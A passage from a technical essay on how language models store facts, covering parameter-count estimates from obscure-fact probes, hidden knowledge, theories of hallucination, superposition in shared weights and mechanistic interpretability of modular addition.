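He then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count:

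*score (%) ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)*

The constant 24.2 follows from Li's published estimates. On this line, a model with 8 billion parameters scores about 39%, and one with 80 billion scores about 54%. To estimate the size of a closed model, he finds its score on the line and reads off the parameter count.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R² = 0.910), but estimating size from score magnifies small errors. A model that scores 8 points above the line looks 3.2 times as large as it is, and Li's 90% interval extends by the same factor in either direction. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. One of the worst predictions put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters.

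For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted knowledge better than active parameter count did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This fits the evidence from invented biographies that experts store facts even when a token doesn't use them. But the difference is probably smaller than it looks. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that most of the active counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In the first version of the study, the typical error in predicting a left-out model's size was 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

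Li also checked whether newer models score higher on obscure facts than older models of the same size. According to the "Densing Law", ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

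This is the best-supported result in the study. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it by allowing for differences between developers and model families, among other things, and it held. Some progress is still possible, because the top of the interval is 4 points a year, about as much as a model would gain from 80% more parameters. We would expect a flat trend if models were near a limit on storage, but the trend could also be flat if web text mentions these facts as rarely as it did before.

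### What the right answers require

Only a very small part of these estimates follows from information theory, although the study's name suggests that they all do because random facts can't be compressed. If a model gets all 1,400 questions right and each answer takes about 9 bits, as a founding year does, the answers take 12,600 bits in total. At the 2 bits per parameter that well-trained networks have been measured to store, this requires about 6,300 parameters. If we instead allow all 16 bits of each parameter to hold facts, so that we don't rely on that measurement, it requires fewer than 800.

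Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters. The step from 6,300 to 4.7 trillion depends on the calibration, which assumes that the relationship between parameter count and correct answers is about the same in closed models as in the open ones.

A random sample from a known collection would give a stronger bound. Suppose a catalogue lists the founding years of ten million institutions, and a model gets 30% of a random sample right after we deduct lucky guesses. It probably knows about three million of the years, which take 27 million bits, or about 13.5 million parameters at 2 bits each. That bound is still far too low to be a useful estimate of the model's size, but it requires no comparison with other models. We can't scale up Li's scores this way, because he kept and sorted his questions according to which models could answer them instead of drawing them at random from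 a known collection.

### Refusals, training data and a disputed estimate

A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the calibration line, these scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters. At the fifth level of obscurity, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and often bluffed. Li thinks refusals account for most of the difference, but he acknowledges that nobody can tell from outside whether Sonnet 4 still knows the answers. He therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

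Training data can also change the score without any change in size. Li found that a model's chance of getting a fact right depends on how often web text states that fact, which may have little to do with how famous its subject is. Models gave the correct names of prominent entities 73% of the time but their correct founding or opening years only 47% of the time. Accuracy on founding years was also about 20 points higher than prominence would predict for academic journals, and about 31 points lower for towns and other places. Li suggests that citations repeat the details of a journal, while the founding date of a town may appear only in the history section of its encyclopedia page. Training on more encyclopedias and fewer web forums could presumably raise a model's score.

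The scoring rule has caused the largest changes. In Li's first version, a wrong answer lost a point. Li wrote in his paper that a model's score on a level could fall below zero, but his code raised all negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so made the line flatter, with each extra point of score representing a larger increase in size. Sturb and LawrenceC removed this floor, along with 131 wrong or ambiguous questions, many about researchers who share a name.

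| Version | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Sturb and LawrenceC take the size of the change as a sign that the method is unreliable for closed models, which seems fair. They don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right. Li replied with estimates from ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, and those for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. He also said that his AI agent and a coding assistant had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, that nobody had reviewed them, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

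The revised version drops the penalty and removes 89 questions. Li is still its only author, and he says a coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing under his direction. The calibration also includes only a few models with a trillion parameters or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond most of the data. The results for groups of open models are more trustworthy than any of these estimates because anyone can check them against published sizes.

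### From a missing answer to missing knowledge

Models are deliberately trained to refuse some questions, but a model can also attempt an answer and get it wrong even though the information is in its weights. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (December 2024) reported that Llama 3 8B's first choice was correct for 17.2% of questions drawn from the database DBpedia, while the correct answer was among its top five choices for 57.9%. Some of that gap may not reflect hidden knowledge. If a model had narrowed every question down to five equally likely answers, its first choice would be right 20% of the time and its top five would always include the correct answer, even though it had stored only part of each fact.

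Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test in *Inside-Out*. They pair each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and define a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the model scores the right answer higher. For example, two acceptable wordings of the right answer and three plausible wrong answers make six pairs. A model that ranks five of them correctly has a knowledge score of 5/6, or about 0.83.

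The score can come from outside the network, such as the probability the model gives each answer, or from inside it. For the inside score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 2,000 other questions to judge from the network's internal numbers whether a proposed answer was correct. If the inside score ranks answers better than every outside score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

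They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, book authors, manufacturers and record labels. The inside score was higher than the visible score for all three, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so an outsider can't apply a standard correction to a model's visible score.

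The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to these lists by hand, the inside score ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. Someone who saw only the model's 1,000 wrong answers to one of these questions would naturally conclude that it didn't know the right one.

But recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. A model needs at most two bits about the fact to pick the right name out of four, but about 15 to pick it out of 30,000. Gekhman and colleagues' lists were longer than four and came from the model's own mistakes, so they were harder than a typical multiple-choice test. Even so, their result shows only that the network holds enough information to rank those candidates.

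### Asking for the same fact in several ways

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for stored facts using only a model's outputs, so they could include closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's attempts at either task were right.

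To count as *knowing* the fact, the model had to answer four questions without seeing the text, and get each one right in more than half of its attempts. Two questions asked, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning. Letting them reason first reduced the failures to 11% or 12%.

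Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of the two storage tests but all four knowledge tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two tests for 99% of facts but all four tests for only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard for it. Real tests of the same fact are far from independent, so the effect should be smaller in practice, but not all of the gap is a defect in recall.

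The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited ones. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recall. They may well be right, but the stricter test would also turn a modest difference in reliability into a large gap.

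If a model can supply a hard-to-guess fact in even one setting, the fact must be somewhere in the weights, so which explanation is correct doesn't matter much for the question of storage. The researchers chose facts that the preceding text doesn't give away, although 100 words of context may still narrow the possibilities.

Reversed questions show how one stored fact can support some answers and not others. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When given four options, models did about as well or better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions. A simpler explanation may be that a model given a list of bands checks where each one first played, which requires only the forward fact.

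When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. We would expect a smaller difference if reasoning mainly helped the models guess. On Li's questions, reasoning helped most at the middle levels of obscurity and not at all at the highest, which also suggests that it helps models retrieve facts but can't supply missing ones.

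A failure to answer is better evidence of missing knowledge in a small model than in a large one. Google's Gemma 3 1B failed the storage test for 85% of the facts, and the 27B version failed it for 23%. But even a small model might give more correct answers with different wording or a longer context, so its correct answers set only a lower limit on what it stores. The only firm upper limit is the size of the file.

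### From a false answer to a full memory

Confident false answers, usually called *hallucinations*, seem to suggest that a model has run out of room. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a mathematical version of this idea. (This is Jingwei Li, not Bojie Li, who wrote the probes.)

They imagine a very large set of plausible claims, of which a few are true. The true ones follow no pattern. The model sees every true claim in training and may treat all others as false, so it never has to guess about something it hasn't seen. When asked about a claim, it gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Guo and Li prove that, as true claims become a vanishing share of all plausible ones, the least memory that the model needs per fact is

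*KL(F ‖ N) = Σ F(s) × log₂(F(s) ÷ N(s))*

Here *F(s)* is the share of facts that receive the confidence *s*, and *N(s)* is the share of non-facts that do. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two sets of scores differ. If facts and non-facts receive the same scores in the same proportions, every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the model needs no memory. If the model accepts every fact and one in 32 non-facts, the sum has one nonzero term, 1 × log₂(1 ÷ (1/32)), which is 5 bits per fact.

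Suppose a club has assigned 1,000 membership numbers, chosen at random from a billion possible ones, and a model has only 5,000 bits to store them. Storing them exactly takes about 20 bits per number, even with efficient coding. So the model could store about 250 of them exactly, but it would then have no capacity left to distinguish the other 750 from unassigned numbers.

Alternatively, it could keep a five-bit check code for each number, calculated from the digits by a fixed formula. To test a number, it would work out the code and compare it with the stored one. Every real member would pass, and so would one in 32 of the other numbers, or about 31 million. (This simple version needs some extra memory to find the right code. Guo and Li describe a method that avoids nearly all of it.)

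Training on the usual logarithmic loss would favour the second approach, even though it sounds much worse. In a test where half the numbers belong to members, a model that remembers nothing gives every number a confidence of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that stores 250 exact numbers does best by giving all the others a confidence of about 0.43, which lowers the loss to 0.86 bits. A model that stores check codes gives 0.97 to every number that passes and 0 to the rest, and its loss is 0.10 bits.

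Guo and Li prove that only one pattern of confidence is optimal for this kind of loss. The model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a small share of non-facts exactly that confidence too, and gives the remaining non-facts zero. A stricter threshold therefore can't remove the false claims without also removing the facts.

A model can accept fewer falsehoods if it uses its memory differently and gives up some facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, prove a limit on this exchange. If the model has *R* bits per fact and accepts a share *a* of the facts, then

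*share of non-facts accepted ≥ 2^(−(R + h(a)) ÷ a)*

where *h(a)* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *a*. (They use natural logarithms, and this is the same formula in bits.) With 5 bits per fact, a model that accepts every member has to accept at least one non-member in 32. If it turns away 10% of members, the limit falls to one in 67. If it turns away half, it falls to one in 4,096, which is still more than 240,000 of the billion numbers.

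The number of wrong answers a model would accept for a question depends on how many plausible ones there are. If a university could have opened in any of 500 years, a model that accepts one false claim in 32 would accept about 16 wrong years as readily as the right one. With 9 bits per fact, it would accept only about one wrong year. Writing down the year also takes roughly 9 bits.

### Does the theory describe trained models?

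Guo and Li trained small transformers to tell a set of 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other such strings. As the theory predicts, the networks gave most of the other strings low confidence, but gave some about as much as the strings in the set. The networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter, and the KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for their error rates.

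The researchers also added a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, to an existing model, Qwen3.5-2B, and taught it 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). The results were 14% to 22% above the minimum. But the adapter stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, while a similar adapter stored at least 2 bits per parameter in an earlier experiment with random strings and another Qwen model. So the false answers appeared when the adapter was using perhaps a tenth of its capacity.

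This means that a false answer doesn't show that a model's memory is full. The theorem is about how much a model stores about one set of facts, which may be far less than its weights can hold. A large model could accept false birthdays because training devoted few bits to birthdays, for instance if most appeared only once. More parameters might help, but so might repeating each birthday more often in training.

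Facts also share a model's memory with everything else it learns. Xu and colleagues add general rules to the theory and show that, when memory is fixed, using more of it to learn rules leaves less for facts that the rules can't predict. In their experiments, adding training examples that combined several facts did not necessarily make a model better at telling true individual facts from false ones. This competition affected larger models less. A model could therefore become better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts such as birthdays without any change in size.

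Some indirect evidence suggests that particular falsehoods are fixed in a model's weights. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. For pairs of models from different companies, the median rate was zero. This fits the theory, since a model's weights should determine which false claims it accepts. It would also fit a model that knew nothing and always made the same guess. The comparisons also often rest on only a few dozen questions.

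### Other reasons for confident errors

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without assuming a shortage of memory. As Guo and Li describe it, the argument concerns *calibrated* models. When a calibrated model gives each of a set of claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. Such a model must give some probability to plausible claims that weren't in its training data, and since it can't separate the true ones from the false ones, it will sometimes produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the model into a classifier of true and false claims, and they prove that the model's rate of false statements can't fall below a limit set by the classifier's error rate.

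If a person's birthday was not in the training data, a calibrated model that knows nothing else about the person gives each of 365 dates the same probability. If it has to name one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, however many parameters it has. In Guo and Li's theory, the model did see the birthday, and more memory would have helped. An experimenter who controls the training data can tell these cases apart, but an outsider who sees only a wrong date can't.

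A third explanation is that tests reward guessing. In the revised version of Li's test, a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so a model raises its expected score by guessing even if its chance of being right is one in 500. If a wrong answer scored minus one, guessing would raise its expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Developers who train or select models for high scores under the first rule will end up with models that guess.

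Models vary greatly in how readily they guess, but not in the way a shortage of memory would suggest. Li examined the more obscure questions that models failed to answer correctly. GPT-4.1 gave false answers to 98% or 99% of them and declined the rest. The mini and nano versions of GPT-5, which are probably much smaller, gave false answers to only 3% or 4%. OpenAI evidently changed when its models decline to answer, which made false answers rarer without any sign that the models had stored more facts.

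That is consistent with Guo and Li's theory, which allows a model to avoid falsehoods by rejecting more facts. So we can't tell how full a model is from its rate of false answers unless we also know how many true answers it rejects. A model can also give a false answer about a fact it has stored. By Calderon and colleagues' definitions, GPT-5.2 had stored the fact in more than 70% of the cases it got wrong.

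## How facts and features share the same weights

Trained networks store far more facts in their weights than they could if each fact had its own parameters, so facts must share parameters. We therefore can't estimate how many facts a model holds by dividing its parameter count by the number each fact needs, or find out what it knows by examining its neurons one at a time.

### One neuron for each fact

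In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward block follows the attention part and processes each token separately. The block consists of neurons, each of which multiplies the token's numbers by its own incoming weights and adds up the products. If the total is positive, the neuron adds its outgoing weights, scaled by that total, to the block's output.

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward blocks work like a store of labelled entries. A neuron's incoming weights are the *key*, which determines when it responds, and its outgoing weights are the *value*, which it adds to the block's output when it responds. A neuron that responded to "the capital of France" and pushed the output towards "Paris" would hold that fact.

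Storing one fact per neuron would be extremely wasteful. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron has at least 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights. Even if all 8 billion parameters belonged to such neurons, there would be fewer than a million of them. A fact that picks one answer out of 30,000 carries about 15 bits, so the model would store about 0.002 bits per parameter. That is roughly a thousandth of the 2 bits per parameter that researchers have measured in smaller networks. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, make the same objection in general terms: models that assign facts to individual neurons can't explain how storage grows with size in trained networks. (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward block.)

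### A fact as a pair of directions

We can picture a list of *d* numbers as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space. The *overlap* of two arrows of length one measures how closely their directions agree. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and it equals 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose one arrow, *e*, stands for the question "capital of France" and another, *u*, stands for "Paris". A grid of weights links them if the weight in row *i* and column *j* is *uᵢ × eⱼ*. Multiplying this grid by any input *x* gives *u* scaled by the overlap between *e* and *x*, so the input *e* produces *u*, and an input at right angles to *e* produces zero.

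We store more facts by adding their grids together. For example, three facts can share one grid of four weights. The three questions point in directions 120° apart, and so do the three answers.

| Fact | Question | Answer | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Japan → Tokyo | (−0.5, 0.87) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
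| Kenya → Nairobi | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Stored weight | | | −0.75 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.75 |

If we put in the arrow for France, the output is (−0.75, 1.30). Its overlap is 1.5 with Paris and −0.75 with each of the other capitals, so the network's answer is "Paris". The other two countries work equally well, as would any other pairing of the three countries with the three capitals. All three facts contribute to the top-left weight, −0.75, and nobody could recover any of them from that number alone.

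Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, work out how far this can go. If the questions had to be at right angles to one another, a *d × d* grid could store only *d* facts. With random directions, which overlap slightly, it can store a number roughly proportional to *d*², the number of weights. ("Roughly" again ignores logarithmic factors.)

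The limit comes from interference between facts. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*. When we ask about one fact, every other fact raises or lowers a wrong answer's score by about 1/*d*. Because these contributions partly cancel, *N* of them add up to only about √*N*/*d*, while the right answer scores about 1. With *d* = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the interference is about 0.1, and the right answer will almost certainly score highest for every fact. With a million facts, the interference is as large as the right answer's score.

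"Proportional to the number of weights" can still mean much less than training achieves. The 10,000 facts in this example carry about 118,000 bits and the grid has a million weights, so it stores about 0.12 bits per parameter. (This leaves out the tables that hold the directions, which are random and contain nothing about the facts.)

The result for grids also requires every fact to have a different answer. If there were only two possible answers, the grid would be no more powerful than a perceptron with 1,000 weights, so its million weights could store only about 2,000 random facts.

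This method works without the extremely high-precision parameters that the √*N* constructions need. Nichani and colleagues show that a version with low-precision weights also works, and that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the required grid. This makes the method a more plausible guide to what training might produce.

### Recall in a whole transformer

Adding neurons reduces the interference. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the neurons in effect raise the overlap between two questions to a power. Cubing, for example, leaves a question's overlap with itself at 1 but shrinks an overlap of 0.1 with another question to 0.001. A block with *m* neurons can then store a number of facts roughly proportional to *m × d*, which can be far more than a *d × d* grid holds.

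Their main theorem concerns a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward block. Each prompt contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. The attention layer picks out the subject and the relation and adds their directions together, and the feed-forward block turns the sum into the answer. With *S* subjects and *R* relations there are *S × R* facts. The theorem states that some setting of the weights gets every fact right if, up to logarithmic factors:

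- the attention heads have a combined width of at least *S + R*
- *m × d* is at least *S × R*
- *m* is at least the number of facts that share the most common answer

For 10,000 people with ten attributes each, the attention heads need a combined width of about 10,000, and the feed-forward block needs about 100,000 parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that tokens have random directions and that neurons have an unusual response curve, so it shows what is possible but doesn't describe how a practical model works.

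The attention layer can also store facts if it has enough parameters. When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on 32 subjects and 32 relations, networks with fewer feed-forward parameters could learn as many facts if they had more attention parameters. The number of facts a network could learn grew in proportion to its total parameter count. You therefore can't tell how many facts a transformer stores, or where, from the size of its feed-forward blocks alone.

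Garcia and colleagues have since found a more efficient construction, with an explicit formula for the weights. For *F* facts, they prove that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by at least

*1 − C × √(F log F ÷ (m × d))*

where *C* is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. To keep the difference positive, *F* log *F* can grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. Each fact takes about log *F* bits to store, so this amounts to a fixed number of bits per parameter, which is the best growth that the counting limit allows.

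*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Hazy Research, 2026) describes a construction whose best version needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues to store the same number of facts. Trained networks need fewer still, and the paper reports that its construction comes within 6 to 10 times their parameter count.

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly, but in real language models they are not. Garcia and colleagues show that interference increases when questions or answers cluster together. Two networks of the same size may therefore be able to store different numbers of facts, depending on how similar the facts' representations are in each network.

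Storing a fact may also be useless in practice if the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. Attention passes on a slightly distorted version of the question, so the margin must be large enough that the distortion doesn't change which answer scores highest. In one experiment, Garcia and colleagues took feed-forward blocks that already stored every fact and inserted them into a transformer. The complete network still gave wrong answers until the margins were larger.

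Shared weights also make facts hard to edit, because changing the weights that hold one fact can disturb others. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts in a small transformer, the scores of earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30% on a measure that rewards changing the right facts and leaving the rest alone. Replacing the whole feed-forward block with a newly built one gave nearly perfect scores.

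### More features than dimensions

Networks can also represent more *features* than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a city.

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but we could give five features directions 72° apart, like the points of a star. To represent a feature, the network adds a vector of length 1 in that feature's direction. To check for a feature, it measures the overlap with that feature's direction. If only one feature is present, the overlap is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the right one.

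If two features that are not neighbours are present, each reads only 0.19, and the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The same threshold then misses both present features and falsely detects the absent one.

More dimensions make room for far more directions. As Basareh and colleagues note, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly orthogonal directions (directions almost at right angles) can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A short argument shows why. Two random directions in *d* dimensions overlap by more than ε, in either direction, with a probability of at most 2*e*^(−*d*ε²/2). Since *M* directions form about *M*²/2 pairs, some arrangement keeps every overlap within ε as long as

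*M < e^(dε²/4)*

At Llama's width of 4,096, the lemma guarantees room for about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2. This may help explain why the width that Basareh and colleagues' networks needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, although the lemma isn't about trained networks.

Having many more feature directions than dimensions is useful only if few features are present at once. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 has a million features with random directions, and the network uses a threshold of 0.5 to decide which are present. If 40 are present, the interference on any other feature is typically about 0.1, and there will usually be no false alarms. If 100 are present, the interference rises to about 0.16, which produces nearly 700 false alarms among the million features, far more than the 100 correct detections.

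The proofs by Nichani and colleagues have the same restriction. In their construction, an attention head selects relevant tokens by comparing each token with a sum of the relevant tokens' directions. In *d* dimensions, such a sum can combine at most about *d* directions, reduced by a logarithmic factor.

Superposition lets a network represent an exponential number of features, but a layer of this width can still pass on at most 65,536 bits of information. Specifying which 40 of a million features are present takes about 640 bits.

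### Computing with overlapping features

A network needs far less capacity to give a feature a direction than to compute whether the feature is present. For example, a feature might be on only when two others, *a* and *b*, are both on. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(*a + b* − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is 0. Computing every feature this way would take one neuron per feature.

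The network can use fewer neurons by giving each feature a code of, for example, eight neurons, most of which also belong to other features' codes. Each of the eight turns on when both of the feature's inputs are present. All eight are therefore on when the feature is present, while an absent feature usually has only a few of its neurons on by chance. If the codes are random and 5% of the neurons are on, an absent feature has about a 1 in 26 billion chance of having all eight on. If half are on, the chance is 1 in 256, so this method also depends on most features being absent.

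Sharing neurons can reduce the number of parameters only so far, because the weights still have to specify which inputs each new feature combines. Suppose a feed-forward block has to compute a billion features, each from an arbitrary pair of a billion existing ones. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs, so recording one choice takes about 59 bits, and recording all billion choices takes about 59 billion bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the block needs at least 3.7 billion parameters.

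If the block has as many neurons as the layer is wide, it needs a width of at least 43,000. Merely representing a billion features, with overlaps of at most 0.2, takes a width of only about 2,100. (The calculation assumes that the features' directions are fixed in advance, since a designer could otherwise use them to store some of the choices.)

In general, the number of parameters needed to compute *M* arbitrary features of this kind grows at least as fast as *M* log *M*. The width needed to compute them grows at least as fast as the square root of that, while the width needed to represent them grows only as log *M*. The parameter count therefore limits how many arbitrary combinations a network can compute, but we can infer little from it about how many features the network represents. A set of combinations that follows a rule may need far fewer parameters.

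### Writing the weights by hand

If researchers understood how trained networks pack facts into shared weights, they should be able to write down equally good weights without training. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes an early attempt to do this. A small trained network learned a random table at about 2 bits per parameter. The best construction the author found stored 1.58 bits per parameter, and he couldn't explain the difference.

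In 2026, a group of interpretability researchers turned this into a public challenge. The task is to memorise a list of random facts, each linking an ordered pair of tokens to a label. The suggested network adds the first token's set of weights to the second token's, passes the sums through one layer of ReLU neurons, and uses another set of weights to score the labels. Entrants may choose the weights by any procedure except gradient descent or another general-purpose optimiser, because the procedure is supposed to embody an explanation of how the facts are stored.

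The organisers' own solution gives each label a distinctive set of neurons, much like the codes described above, but signals the label by turning those neurons off. It chooses the incoming weights so that every fact with a given label turns off all of that label's neurons and leaves as many others on as possible. Each label then loses points for any of its neurons that are on, so the correct label scores exactly zero and, with luck, all the others score less. The method uses "off" as the signal because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its total is negative, whereas neurons that are on can have very different outputs.

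| How the weights were chosen | Facts stored at 90% accuracy, relative to a trained network |
|---|---|
| All by training | 1 |
| Incoming weights by hand, outgoing weights by training | About 1/3.5 |
| All by hand | About 1/9.7 |

At 90% accuracy, the number of facts stored in the handwritten networks grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, as it did in the trained networks. When every answer had to be right, the handwritten networks fell further behind the trained ones as they grew, and at one size they stored about 27 times fewer facts.

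*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that finds the weights by solving a system of equations. In the organisers' preliminary tests, an adapted version beat both the handwritten solution and the partly trained one but fell well short of full training.

Matching the trained networks' capacity wouldn't show that someone had understood them. The organisers have a handwritten solution that stores a label for every possible pair of tokens in a network with one more neuron than there are tokens. Each possible first token has its own neuron and turns off the other first tokens' neurons. The second token then sets the strength of the remaining neuron to a number that stands for the label. This solution is very efficient, but only two neurons are on for each fact, and the organisers doubt that training would ever produce anything like it.

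Their main solution doesn't closely resemble a trained network either. Its incoming weights take only three values, while the weights of a network trained to store as much as it can are spread over a continuous range. The trained networks also seem to identify labels by which neurons are on, not by which are off. So although researchers have traced how some networks do addition, they still can't fully explain how a one-layer network stores a random list.

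Soon after the challenge appeared, one of the organisers reported that AI agents had found handwritten solutions that seemed to store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. He had not yet verified these solutions, but he had already given the agents the harder goal of finding ones whose weights and neuron activity also look like those of a trained network.

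## Telling calculation from recall by looking inside

Researchers have had more success explaining how networks add than how they store lists of random facts. A network that adds correctly might look up each sum, follow a procedure or combine many rough rules, and its parameter count rarely shows which. To find out, researchers *intervene* by changing something inside the network as it runs, then check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

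### Adding by turning dials

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters, about 227,000 in total, could hold the full table of answers nine times over, so the network's size is no evidence that it calculates.

The finished network represents each number as positions on five dials. On one of them, each hour moves the pointer by 14/113 of a turn. To add 50 and 80, the network combines the two positions, 0.195 and 0.912 of a turn, which gives 1.106. Without the whole turn, that is 0.106, which is also the position for 17, the right answer (130 − 113). It combines the positions using identities such as

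*cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B*

Each possible answer *c* then gets a score, which (apart from a weight for each dial) is

*score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52*

One dial doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. On the first dial, an answer that is eight hours out scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a whole turn. When all five dials are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

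If this account is right, removing the five frequencies from the network's output should ruin its performance, and removing everything else should do no harm. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The formula also explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

The same test showed a change during training that neither size nor behaviour revealed. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised them during the first 1,400 passes through the data, when removing the five frequencies did little damage. Over the next 8,000 passes the damage grew, because the network was coming to rely on those frequencies even for sums it had memorised. Its loss stayed flat during this time, on both the training sums and the others. It started getting the other sums right only afterwards,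 as it shed its memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats such a network as containing two circuits (sets of parts that carry out a task), one that memorises and one that generalises.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

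Networks that multiply on a clock looked much messier inside than those that add, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them differently. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. Multiplying therefore amounts to adding exponents. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, the network's weights showed a few clear frequencies, as in the addition network. An investigator who fails to find an algorithm may therefore be describing the network in the wrong terms.

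Findings about one network may not apply to another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in earlier studies, changing the training settings could produce different circuits for clock addition.

### Many rough rules

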